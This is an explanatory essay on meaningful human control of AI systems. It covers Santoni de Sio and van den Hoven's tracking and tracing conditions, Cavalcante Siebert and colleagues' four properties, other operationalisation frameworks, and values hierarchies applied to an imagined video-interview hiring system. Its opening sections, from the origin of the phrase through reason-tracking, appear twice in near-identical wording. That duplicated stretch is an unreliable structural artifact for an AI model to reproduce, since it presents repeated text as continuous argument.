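# Meaningful human control as design requirements for AI systems

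## Tracking, tracing and the problem of building to them

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should stay in control of an AI system, and answerable for it, even when they do not operate it moment by moment. The idea grew out of arguments about weapons that pick their own targets, and researchers have since applied it to self-driving cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. Its best-known version comes from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, who proposed two conditions as design requirements. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires that some person can properly answer for what it does. Engineers have found these requirements hard to use.

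### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as legal so long as the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the two statements and called on the government to clarify what it meant. Even with a fully autonomous weapon, a person sets some parameters of the mission, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out very little.

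Article 36 asked for *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*, and listed what that would take. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A human operator has to start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later added that control must amount to more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

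As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, observed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over weapon systems, certain critical functions of those systems, or each attack.

A second, older strand of the idea comes from philosophy. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn can no longer predict what those machines will do, so it is unfair to hold these people responsible for it. He thought we must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. The term now means a harm that a system causes and for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Suppose an armed drone selects a target by itself and kills civilians. The commander did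 not choose that target, the programmer did not foresee it, and blaming the drone makes no sense. A law making the commander responsible would not help much. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that holding a person responsible for something they did not really control may be unfair and also hard to enforce in court.

### The two conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their framework from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

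The tracking condition, which adapts the part about reasons, requires a decision-making system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware stand between the person and the effect. The standard comparison is a thermometer, whose mercury column tracks a room's temperature by rising and falling with it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) adds that the column should stay where it is if the humidity changes and the temperature does not. Likewise, a system that tracks human reasons changes its behaviour when those reasons change and ignores unrelated factors.

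It is easy to forget about the humidity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell the case of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and got every new picture right. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. Had anyone shown it a husky in the snow, it would have answered "wolf". A perfect record was compatible with tracking the wrong thing entirely. Tracking, in the sense they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, concerns what the system *would* do if matters were otherwise, and a log of past successes cannot settle that unless the log happens to contain the right variations. (Conditionals of this kind also lend themselves to statement in formal logic.)

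A system has to track both the world and the reasons. If a commander would call off an attack on finding children at the target, the system has to detect whether children are there and treat their presence as a reason to hold back. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* calls these world-tracking and reason-tracking.

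## Tracking, tracing and the problem of building to them

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should stay in control of an AI system, and answerable for it, even when they do not operate it moment by moment. The idea grew out of arguments about weapons that pick their own targets, and researchers have since applied it to self-driving cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the best-known version, which proposes two conditions as design requirements. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and the second, tracing, is that some person can properly answer for what it does. Engineers have found these conditions hard to use as requirements.

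### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" became common through Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as legal so long as the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the two statements and called on the government to clarify what it meant. Someone sets some of the mission parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out very little.

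Article 36 asked for *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks* and listed three requirements. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, why a particular object has been identified as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. A later Article 36 briefing (2015) added that control must amount to more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

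As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, observed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks". This left it unclear whether they wanted control over weapon systems, over certain critical functions of those systems, or over each attack.

A second, older strand of the idea comes from philosophy. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn can no longer predict what those machines will do, so it is unfair to hold these people responsible for it. He thought people could only give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. The term now means a harm that a system causes and for which no one can fairly be held responsible. Suppose an armed drone selects a target by itself and kills civilians. The commander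 did not choose that target, the programmer did not foresee it, and blaming the drone makes no sense. A law that made the commander responsible would not help much because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, holding someone responsible who lacked real control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

### The two conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their framework from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

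The tracking condition adapts the part about reasons by requiring that a decision-making system "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware separate the person from the effect. The usual comparison is a thermometer, whose mercury column rises and falls with the temperature of a room. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, add that the column should stay where it is if the humidity changes and the temperature does not. Likewise, a system that tracks human reasons changes its behaviour when those reasons change and ignores unrelated factors.

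It is easy to forget about the humidity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell the case of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and got every new picture right. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. Had anyone shown it a husky in the snow, it would have answered "wolf". A perfect record was compatible with tracking the wrong thing entirely. Tracking, in the sense they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, concerns what the system *would* do if matters were otherwise, and a log of past successes cannot settle that unless the log happens to contain the right variations. (Conditionals of this kind also lend themselves to statement in formal logic.)

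A system has to track both the world and human reasons. If a commander would call off an attack on finding children at the target, the system has to detect whether children are there and treat their presence as grounds for holding back. It can do either without the other. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with people working alongside swarms of robots in emergencies, calls the first world-tracking and the second reason-tracking.

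The tracing condition adapts the requirement that the mechanism be one's own. At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards that person because of those effects. The word "tracing" comes from cases like the drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

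The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility for its use but overrate the weapon because nobody trained them properly. The organisation has the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility, but no single person has both, so a responsibility gap opens. The condition is also partly meant to ensure that people are able and motivated to prevent things from going wrong.

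A system can satisfy both the tracking and tracing conditions without being good. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, both are satisfied when a commander, to gain an advantage, launches a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict. She is responsible for the attack, which is a crime.

### Proximal and distal reasons

A driver turns right to leave the motorway because she is going home to get an early night before work. Each of these reasons explains the turn. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange such reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what the system does. Proximal reasons, like the intention to steer right, are simple and close to the action. Distal reasons, like the plan to get home safely, are more general and further from it. Further out still are laws and social norms, which are the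 reasons of a legislature or a society and constrain what drivers may plan.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale of proximal to distal reasons to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla Model S failed to detect a lorry crossing the road and drove into it. The car was in Autopilot mode, a driver-assistance feature that requires constant supervision. Judged by proximal reasons alone, the car was under control, since it would have slowed if the driver had braked. But he also had a more distal reason, to arrive alive, and the car did not respond to it. Its sensors missed the lorry, and it had no way to register that the driver was not going to step in. It therefore did not slow down gradually and stop in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest it might have done.

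On this reading, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue, more automation can mean *more* meaningful human control, if it makes the car respond better to the reasons that matter. Many people will find this odd. On an older view from traffic psychology, due to John Michon, a driver controls a car to the extent that it responds to her plans, manoeuvres or operations, and one could conclude that handing operations to the machine reduces her control and taking them back restores it. The crash is a convenient case for Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, though, because nobody disputes that the driver's wish to survive was a relevant reason. In most design decisions, the relevant reason is less clear.

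### What an engineer still lacks

A team building a car to these conditions will first want to know whose reasons the car should follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven openly leave this unsettled. They require the reasons to be human, but these may belong to drivers, designers, programmers or legislators. The choice determines whether a system meets the tracking condition. The unlawful weapon above tracks its commander's reasons well enough, but it does not track those of the people who drafted the laws of war.

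In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp argues that the system must track normative reasons, which actually count for or against an action, rather than whatever happens to motivate somebody. That seems right, but on many moral theories, he notes, some normative reasons apply to everyone, and a system's response to such a reason doesn't single out anyone as responsible. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) respond by tying reasons to roles. Their example is an AI agent that manages a professor's correspondence. Each meeting it declines is locally justified, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students. This conflicts with her commitment to mentoring, a distal reason she has because she is their supervisor. Baum, Kiener and colleagues accept that their solution works only where someone occupies such a role. They also ask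 the professor to write the commitment down in advance, in a form the agent can follow and she can revise, so much of the difficulty now lies in getting that document right.

The reasons a system should track can also conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a rule under which the system responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, a tired driver tries to accelerate past a wrecked car, and his own car disconnects the pedals, pulls over and tells him to go and help, because the duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to get home. They do not recommend such a car. A different rule could favour the driver, and they say that which reasons a car should track is a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree.

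The rule is not ready to code, because its inputs are reasons that are already labelled and ranked, and no sensor supplies those. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask whether the tracking condition means that every AI system must be morally sensitive. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this worry is misplaced, because the whole arrangement of people, devices, roads and rules has to do the tracking. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it runs in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. This reply works as philosophy, but it means that the car would fail a test on its own and pass one on its road. The team therefore has to decide in advance which part of the arrangement is supposed to respond to which reason, and who maintains that part.

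The conditions also don't specify any quantities. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that in practice someone must set a threshold for how reliably a system responds, and that it will vary by setting. A robot in a hospital, for example, should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. They give no figure, and it is hard to see how they could have. The requirement that people understand the system has the same problem. They cite a former war crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would need to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that battlespace, whether staff could deactivate it at once, and how well its software resists tampering. They doubt that commanders could assess all of this in practice, and the conditions don't specify how much would be enough. The phrase "in a position to understand"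 makes the requirement even less clear, since having a manual arguably puts someone in that position even if they never read it.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to ease the problem by treating tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to a greater or lesser extent, which suits engineering better than a strict pass or fail. This approach still requires a way to measure how well a system meets them. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, judged that the concept still lacked sufficiently explicit guidelines for practice and that attempts to supply them were diverging. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties that a system ought to have in response to the open questions.

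### Requirements, measures and proxies

Operationalization means turning an abstract concept into things one can build and check. Requirements, measures and proxies are easy to confuse here. A requirement specifies what to build, a measure is a way to check that it is there, and a proxy is something easier to observe that stands in for what one wants to know.

The Tesla case can illustrate a requirement, a measure and a proxy. "If the driver does not react to repeated warnings, the car slows down and stops in a safe place" is a requirement. To measure whether the car meets it, testers could ignore the warnings on many runs and record how often and how soon the car stops. A questionnaire that asks drivers how much in control they felt would be a proxy for their control, and not a very reliable one, because a driver who trusts the car too much may feel fully in control until it hits a lorry.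 A proxy can match the real thing in every case so far and still fail in a new one, as snow did for the wolf classifier.

This is why *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) examines how questionnaire answers relate to behavioural measurements in an experiment on partially automated driving. Agreement between the two would give some support to the questionnaires, but it would not show that the car was under meaningful human control, because neither a driver's feelings nor her behaviour reveals whether the car also responds to the reasons of legislators or other road users.

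Calvert describes a cascade model for automated vehicles that rates how far each person involved could exert meaningful control and turns the ratings into a score. The score needs scrutiny because it is a proxy for drivers' control if the ratings record what drivers are supposed to understand, and much closer to a measure if they come from testing what drivers do understand.

Support for building to tracking and tracing comes from several kinds of work. Conceptual argument can show that a proposed requirement follows from one of the two conditions, though not that anyone can meet it. Design methods show whether a team can turn the idea into a specification and record how it did so. In tests of machines, researchers can vary one reason, hold everything else fixed and see whether the behaviour changes. Experiments with people show whether the person who is supposed to understand and intervene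 does so, at least during a short laboratory session. Researchers have to observe systems at work to learn what happens after months of routine use, when people are under time pressure and haven't read the manual.

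## Four proposed properties and the argument for them

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties for a human-AI system, their term for the people and the AI taken together. First, the system should have an explicit moral operational design domain, which states where it ought and ought not to operate as well as where it technically can. Second, the people and the AI should have compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other's limits. Third, nobody should bear more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system justify. Fourth, explicit links should connect the AI's actions to people who know they are morally responsible for them.

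### A recruiter with four hours

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues apply the properties to two imaginary cases, a partly automated car and a hiring system. In the hiring case, applicants record video answers to questions that the employer wrote in advance. A machine-learning model turns their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice into scores for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. The model was trained on interviews with current employees, paired with their annual performance evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software compiles the list for the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer receive an explanation of them. The employer likes the system because it costs less than screening staff, and hopes that it will discriminate less than people do. But a model trained on current staff may well prefer applicants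 who resemble them.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the system scores 1,000 recorded interviews and passes 200. One recruiter, who nominally has the final say, has four hours to confirm the list. Without breaks, she has 72 seconds for each candidate who passed and no time for the 800 who failed. Checking all 1,000 would leave her about 14 seconds each.

| Property | Question for the hiring system | Condition it serves |
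|---|---|---|
| Explicit moral operational design domain | Has the employer written down which jobs the system may score people for, and on what grounds it must not reject anyone? | Tracking and tracing |
| Compatible representations | Does a high score for creativity correspond to what the recruiter and the applicants understand by the word? | Mainly tracking |
| Ability and authority that match responsibility | Can the recruiter really overturn a result in the time she has? | Mainly tracing |
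| Explicit links to aware people | Can anyone find out who set the pass mark, and did that person realise what it would do to applicants? | Tracing |

Some of these assignments are firmer than others. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues connect the moral domain to both tracking and tracing, because writing it down makes people aware of their responsibility and keeping the AI inside it makes the system respond to what people consider appropriate. They tie compatible representations to tracking, because a system that represents the situation differently from its users will miss their reasons. But a recruiter who misunderstands what the scores measure also lacks the technical understanding that tracing requires, so compatible representations matter for tracing too.

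They are less clear about whether the ability and authority property belongs to tracking or tracing. It protects people from blame for things they couldn't influence, which suggests tracing, but it is also meant to let them bring a system that has strayed back inside its moral domain, which suggests tracking. In one respect it goes beyond the original tracing condition, which is about understanding, because the recruiter could understand the system perfectly and still have only 72 seconds per candidate.

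### How the group arrived at the list

The paper's thirteen authors worked in engineering, computer science, philosophy of technology, ethnography and design. One of them, Jeroen van den Hoven, had co-written the tracking and tracing conditions. They used the design researcher Kees Dorst's scheme of abductive reasoning, in which a designer knows the value she wants and the working principle that should deliver it, and must devise something that applies the principle. For example, she may want to cross a river and know that arches carry weight, but she still has to design the bridge. Here the value was meaningful human control and the principle was tracking and tracing. The group brainstormed solutions, sorted them into themes and condensed the themes into four properties, which they place somewhere between the "what" and the "how" of a design.

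Abduction is a good way to produce candidate properties, but it doesn't ensure that the list is complete or that another group would have produced the same one. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do not report which ideas they dropped. Nor did they build a system with the properties and compare it with one that lacked them. They made up both the car and the hiring system as illustrations. The mix of disciplines probably helped, since philosophers could object to requirements that had lost their moral point and engineers to ones nobody could build. But all thirteen researchers belonged to one research programme on meaningful human control at Delft University of Technology, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be.

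The case for the four properties is therefore an argument that tracking or tracing would fail without them. The strength of that argument depends on exactly what the properties require.

### Necessary, insufficient and a matter of degree

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues claim that a system which completely lacks any one of the properties is not under meaningful human control, but they accept that a system with all four may still fall short. Each property comes in degrees, and improving a system on any of them should improve its tracking or tracing. They give no general threshold because they think deciding how much is enough takes a thorough qualitative study of each setting.

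The properties seem insufficient. Even if the employer writes a careful moral domain, trains the recruiter, gives her two weeks instead of four hours and logs every decision, the model could still be reacting to how well lit an applicant's room is, as the wolf classifier reacted to snow. Such a model arguably lacks an appropriate representation of the applicant, but then nobody can tell whether that property is present without testing how the model behaves.

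The necessity claim is weak because only the complete absence of a property counts against a system. An employer who writes "the system must treat applicants fairly" on a sheet of paper already has a moral domain of sorts. The claim about improvement matters more to a design team, but it is doubtful as it stands because the properties can compete for the same resources. If the employer attaches a page of explanation to each score and asks the recruiter to record a reason for each decision, the first change improves her representation of the system and the second improves the links. But both use up her 72 seconds, so she may make worse decisions even though they are better documented. A defender could say that the system hasn't improved overall if her ability to control it has dropped. That seems right, but then the team needs to know how much of one property to give up for another, and it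 can't work that out from the list.

### A filter without a log

A system may not need all four properties. For example, a recruiter at a haulage firm might write a one-line spreadsheet rule that removes applicants for driving jobs who have no lorry licence, check a few rows and send the remaining applicants to her manager. She keeps no log, and nobody has written a moral domain for the spreadsheet. Still, the rule responds to the reason she wrote it for, she knows exactly what it does, and she would answer for a mistake. This seems to satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions.

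The same problem arises with a small trained classifier that one person builds, understands and uses alone. It therefore can't be answered by saying that a spreadsheet rule is not AI and that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues only make claims about human-AI systems. A better reply is that the link exists without a log. They define the backward link as the possibility of readily identifying the human decisions behind an outcome, which takes no effort when only one person is involved. This reply defends their definition, but not their further statement that people must explicitly log and report all relevant human decisions.

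Suppose that a year later the recruiter has left, and an applicant complains that the rule failed to recognise his foreign licence. With no log, nobody at the firm can reconstruct what happened or show that she was in control, even though she was. So a log is better understood as evidence of control and a way to keep people answerable after memories fade. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven provide some basis for requiring such evidence, since they had already asked that a system's responsiveness be demonstrable and verifiable. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that explicit links may be a more demanding form of tracing than the original, but they think the links are necessary so that people can inspect the tracing.

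Their case for explicit links is much stronger where many people contribute to a decision, which they discuss as the "problem of many hands". In the hiring example, developers trained the model, someone at the firm set the pass mark and the recruiter confirmed the list, so no one person remembers the whole chain. A more defensible claim is that explicit links become necessary once more people or components contribute than one person can keep track of. The explicit moral domain needs the same qualification, because a recruiter working alone can remember the limits of her spreadsheet, but the developers of the scoring model can't know limits that exist only in her head.

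### What other frameworks would require

Calvert's advice would have led the employer to a different kind of requirement. Calvert reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, consulted six experts about related concepts, and condensed the results into nine principles. Two of them are tracking and tracing, and another is redundancy, meaning a backup for when control fails, which Calvert says the theory had not included. To apply the principles, the employer would chart everyone who can influence the system, from the recruiter to the regulator, and how each of them can change it. The chart might show that nobody at the firm can correct the model. It would help less with the badly lit room, because Calvert leaves most of tracking aside as a matter of the AI's technical design.

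*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) is written for military commanders and puts most of the burden on the person using the system. Kwik searched official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 for common features and arrived at five elements: awareness, weaponeering (matching the weapon to the target), control of the context, prediction and accountability. They follow the order in which a commander plans an attack, so awareness informs the choice of weapon and, together with control of the context, makes prediction possible. Kwik lists three ways awareness fails, all of which could happen to the recruiter. She may not understand the system, she may trust it too much, or she may know too little about the circumstances in which it is working.

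A literature study like this shows what writers on the subject have in common, which is useful for drafting a treaty but is weak evidence that the elements produce control. Calvert also finds it striking that the framework has no human agents besides the operator, though this was probably deliberate. A reviewer of Kwik's manuscript praised the proposition that predictability and accountability are goals of meaningful human control, not facets of it, but the published framework counts both among its five core elements. The difference matters to an engineer, who can install every component and still miss a goal.

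A third option is to require a process. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023) propose one in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, a position paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO. The process starts with a team of lawyers, ethicists, users, developers and others who have a mandate to decide. The team assesses the risks of unintentional harm, states its goals and values, decides whether to encode them in a "harm model" for the machine to follow, and checks the result, for instance in simulation. It repeats these steps periodically. This would help with the hiring system, because the employer would have to discuss its values with other people before the first interview.

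However, the process ends by testing whether unintentional harm stays below a level acceptable under the values the team has set. This test covers only harm, so a system could pass it even if nobody understood the system well enough to be accountable for it. Elands and colleagues call the method promising but "still heavily under research", and note that no institution yet exists to judge whether a team represents everyone it should. Their worked example is a hypothetical scenario in which a commander defends a compound against drones while refugees approach.

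The employer still doesn't know how much control is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini, whose work on weapons Calvert reviews, come closer to an answer with if-then rules. The "if" part describes the mission, its location and how the system works. The "then" part sets the human role on a five-step scale, from a person who selects every target to a machine that selects and attacks on its own. By default they require one of the two strictest levels of human control, and they allow looser control only for exceptions that states have agreed on. A hiring rule might be that if a score alone can end an application, a person must review every rejection. An auditor could check that, unlike most of the requirements above. The difficulty is then in deciding when a rule's conditions are met. One of their sample rules, for example, applies only where the surroundings are structured enough, and somebody has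 to decide which surroundings qualify.

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) also varies the human role, but by risk. It would let AI decide alone in low-risk work such as data entry, have people supervise the AI's proposals in moderate-risk work such as content moderation, and leave the final decision to a person in high-risk work such as surgery. Hiring is not among its examples, so the employer would have to choose a tier, and employers have an obvious interest in choosing a low one. The paper also requires that the human's choice actually shape the outcome, which makes the top tier harder to satisfy in name only. The recruiter, with 72 seconds per name, could remove people from the list of 200, but she couldn't rescue any of the 800 rejected applicants because she never sees them.

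## Deriving requirements with a values hierarchy

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that their four properties do not translate directly into design guidelines, so an employer could agree with all four and still not know what to ask the software company for. They recommend connecting design choices to the moral reasons behind them with a values hierarchy, a documented chain from a value, through norms, to concrete design requirements. The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel proposed it in 2013.

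### Down from a value and back up

Van de Poel's example is housing for laying hens, which he also used in a lecture described in the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018). The top level is a value, animal welfare. The norms below it spell out what respecting that value means in this setting: hens should have enough living space and nests to lay in. The bottom level consists of requirements that a builder can check by measuring, such as at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

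Moving down the hierarchy is called specification. Each step adds content that the level above does not contain, and that content has to come from knowledge of the setting, in this case of hens. Van de Poel held that a norm must be both an appropriate and a sufficient response to its value. Living space is an appropriate response to animal welfare, but it isn't sufficient if hens also suffer without nests. He also asked that each requirement be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims at and which actions achieve that aim.

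Anyone can check whether a requirement is more specific than its norm, but the criteria don't settle whether the norm is appropriate and sufficient. The team has to make that moral judgement. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) stresses that the steps are not deductive. Nobody can derive 450 cm² from the idea of welfare, and a person who accepts the norm can still reject the number.

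To move up the hierarchy, the team asks what each item is for. The floor area is there for the sake of living space, and living space for the sake of welfare. Aizenberg and van den Hoven list four meanings of "for the sake of". The lower item may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that makes it possible without contributing directly, or the removal of an obstacle to it. A team can also start at the bottom and recover the values behind a design whose makers never stated them, as Van de Poel points out in *Design for values* (2024). The hiring system, for instance, compiles the list for the next round automatically, mostly for the sake of cheap screening.

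Designers have to interpret the value at the top of the hierarchy before they can specify it. Van de Poel describes three conceptions of privacy and how each would change the design of a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, users need to be able to choose who sees which data and change those choices later. If it means that data should go only where people consider it appropriate, the team has to find out what people expect and then design for those expectations. The Delft Design for Values Institute argued that the choice of conception should have its own level in the diagram. That seems right, since the diagram would otherwise leave out the decision with the largest consequences.

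### A hierarchy for the hiring system

Human responsibility for hiring decisions is at the top of the employer's hierarchy. It can also be understood in more than one way. If responsibility means only that somebody takes the blame afterwards, a name on a form is enough, but if it means that people can act on their duties while they can still affect the outcome, the recruiter needs time and information.

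Suppose the employer chooses the second conception and takes one norm from each of the two conditions. The tracking norm is that an applicant's score should change when something relevant to the job changes, and otherwise stay the same. The tracing norm is that, for every rejection, at least one person should understand how the system reached it, know that they are accountable for it, and have had a real chance to prevent it. These norms could lead to six requirements, in which the numbers are only illustrative.

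| Requirement | Norm | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before scoring starts, the hiring manager lists the traits the job needs and describes a strong and a weak answer for each. | Tracking | Who decides what the job needs, and whether applicants have a say |
| 2. The team alters the lighting and background in 100 recorded answers. No more than two switch between pass and fail. | Tracking | Which irrelevant factors to test, and why two switches are acceptable |
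| 3. Experienced interviewers supply 50 pairs of answers, one of them better on a listed trait. The better one scores higher in at least 45 pairs. | Tracking | What makes an answer better |
| 4. Whoever sets the pass mark first sees how many past applicants it would have rejected, by sex and age group, and signs to confirm it. | Tracing | Which groups to show, and whether a signature is a sign of awareness |
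| 5. The recruiter can reverse any result, including a rejection, and has at least five minutes for each application. | Tracing | Why five minutes |
| 6. Before starting, the recruiter reviews ten files with known scoring errors and finds at least eight. | Tracing | Which errors are typical |

An auditor could check all six requirements, which is a clear improvement over "the system must treat applicants fairly". But the auditor would be checking only the bottom level of the hierarchy, which depends on choices made higher up. The employer chose responsibility as the top value, where a trade union might have chosen equal treatment. The tracking norm doesn't specify who decides what is "relevant to the job". The tracing norm, like the ability and authority property, is stricter than the original tracing condition, so a team that followed only that condition could drop requirement 5.

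Setting these numbers also involves moral choices. Even a limit of two switches in 100 could let a change of lighting reverse the result for 20 of the 1,000 applicants, if the same rate held for all of them. Testing cannot settle whether that is tolerable, because the answer depends on how much a wrong rejection harms an applicant.

Asking what requirement 5 is for reveals a gap in the reasoning. Five minutes per file makes a considered decision possible without contributing to it directly, which is the third of Aizenberg and van den Hoven's relations. The time does not make the recruiter responsible, or even attentive. Something else has to make the recruiter attentive, and nothing in the table does, though requirement 6 may help a little.

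### Asking the people affected

A team could fill in this table without speaking to a single applicant. Value sensitive design tries to prevent this. Batya Friedman and colleagues developed it in the field of human-computer interaction, and it combines three kinds of investigation that a team repeats and revises in light of each other. In the conceptual part, the team works out whom the technology affects and which values are at stake. In the empirical part, it asks those people about their needs, views and experiences. In the technical part, it builds and evaluates solutions. The people affected include indirect stakeholders, who never use the system but feel its effects, such as the future colleagues of whoever gets the job.

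Aizenberg and van den Hoven list interviews, surveys, card exercises, prototypes and imagined scenarios as ways to ask people what they value. They also recommend separating the goal of an activity from what people gain by doing it together. Software could recommend a suitable set of courses to a university student, but meeting with an adviser also builds trust and lets the adviser support a student who is anxious. Similarly, a job interview lets an applicant ask questions and decide whether to work there. Recorded answers remove that opportunity, and none of the six requirements would restore it.

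In *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (2024), researchers held workshops with patients deciding whether to share their medical data. The patients expressed their values, placed them on a map of the relations between the people involved, constructed an ideal scenario for donating data and discussed the outcome. The researchers then sorted this material into categories and derived requirements for a consent interface.

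Coding takes judgement too. Suppose an applicant in a similar workshop writes, "I want to know what I did wrong." One coder files this under explanation, and the team requires a written reason for every rejection. Another files it under self-improvement, and the team requires feedback on each answer, which is a different and more expensive feature. People may also struggle to say what they value. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), a workshop study of people who use language models as research assistants, describes values as often tacit, so its participants made things as well as talked.

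A team also cannot simply build in whatever people say they value. Van de Poel points out that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or age, but this does not make discrimination a moral value. He wants teams to examine stated values critically, without letting designers or their clients alone decide what counts as moral.

Umbrello (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control over Smart Home Systems*, connects value sensitive design to the tracking and tracing conditions. In one of his cases, a stranger took over an Alabama man's Ring doorbell camera and used it to talk to the man's children. The man's lawsuit claimed that Ring had neither implemented two-factor authentication nor required strong passwords. On Umbrello's reading, the owner did not understand that outsiders could get into the camera, which is a tracing problem. The camera also created a conflict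 between his wish to automate his home's security and his wish to keep his family safe, which is a tracking problem. A team that started from the value of security and worked through legal norms on data privacy could have arrived at a requirement to prompt users during installation to turn on two-factor authentication, with a short explanation of the risk.

Umbrello draws his hierarchy for a fictional homeowner called Mary. The value at the top is efficiency, her reason for buying a smart assistant, and one of the norms below it is to maximise autonomy. He remarks that a law requiring open interfaces between devices could just as easily take that norm's place, which would change the requirements. A team that starts from efficiency could end up with a convenient house that nobody understands, so the hierarchy secures meaningful human control only if somebody puts control or responsibility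 into it.

Umbrello interviewed no one for this study, and he says the approach still needs real cases. For *Stakeholder values and platform wars*, Ligtvoet, van de Kaa and colleagues interviewed stakeholders about smart meters and home energy systems in the Netherlands, but they studied acceptance of the meters and their standards, not control over them.

### Two teams, two hierarchies

A second team with the same hiring brief would probably produce a different table. If the team included rejected applicants, it might require that applicants see their scores, or refuse to score facial expressions. The method gives little help in deciding what not to build. When someone at the 2018 lecture asked whether it would be better not to design a battery cage, Van de Poel agreed that the question mattered morally but said his approach didn't cover it.

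Some of the variation comes from a team's moral outlook. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), an empirical study, concluded that different ethical theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology and recommended drawing on several theories.

Van de Poel replied in the lecture that people can use the hierarchy to map their disagreement. If both teams accept the tracing norm and differ only over five minutes or ten, they can run a trial. If one team thinks responsibility means having someone to blame, a trial won't help, and they need to return to the top of the hierarchy. This is a good reply when the hierarchy is an aid to discussion, but a poor one when an employer presents a finished hierarchy as proof that the requirements are right.

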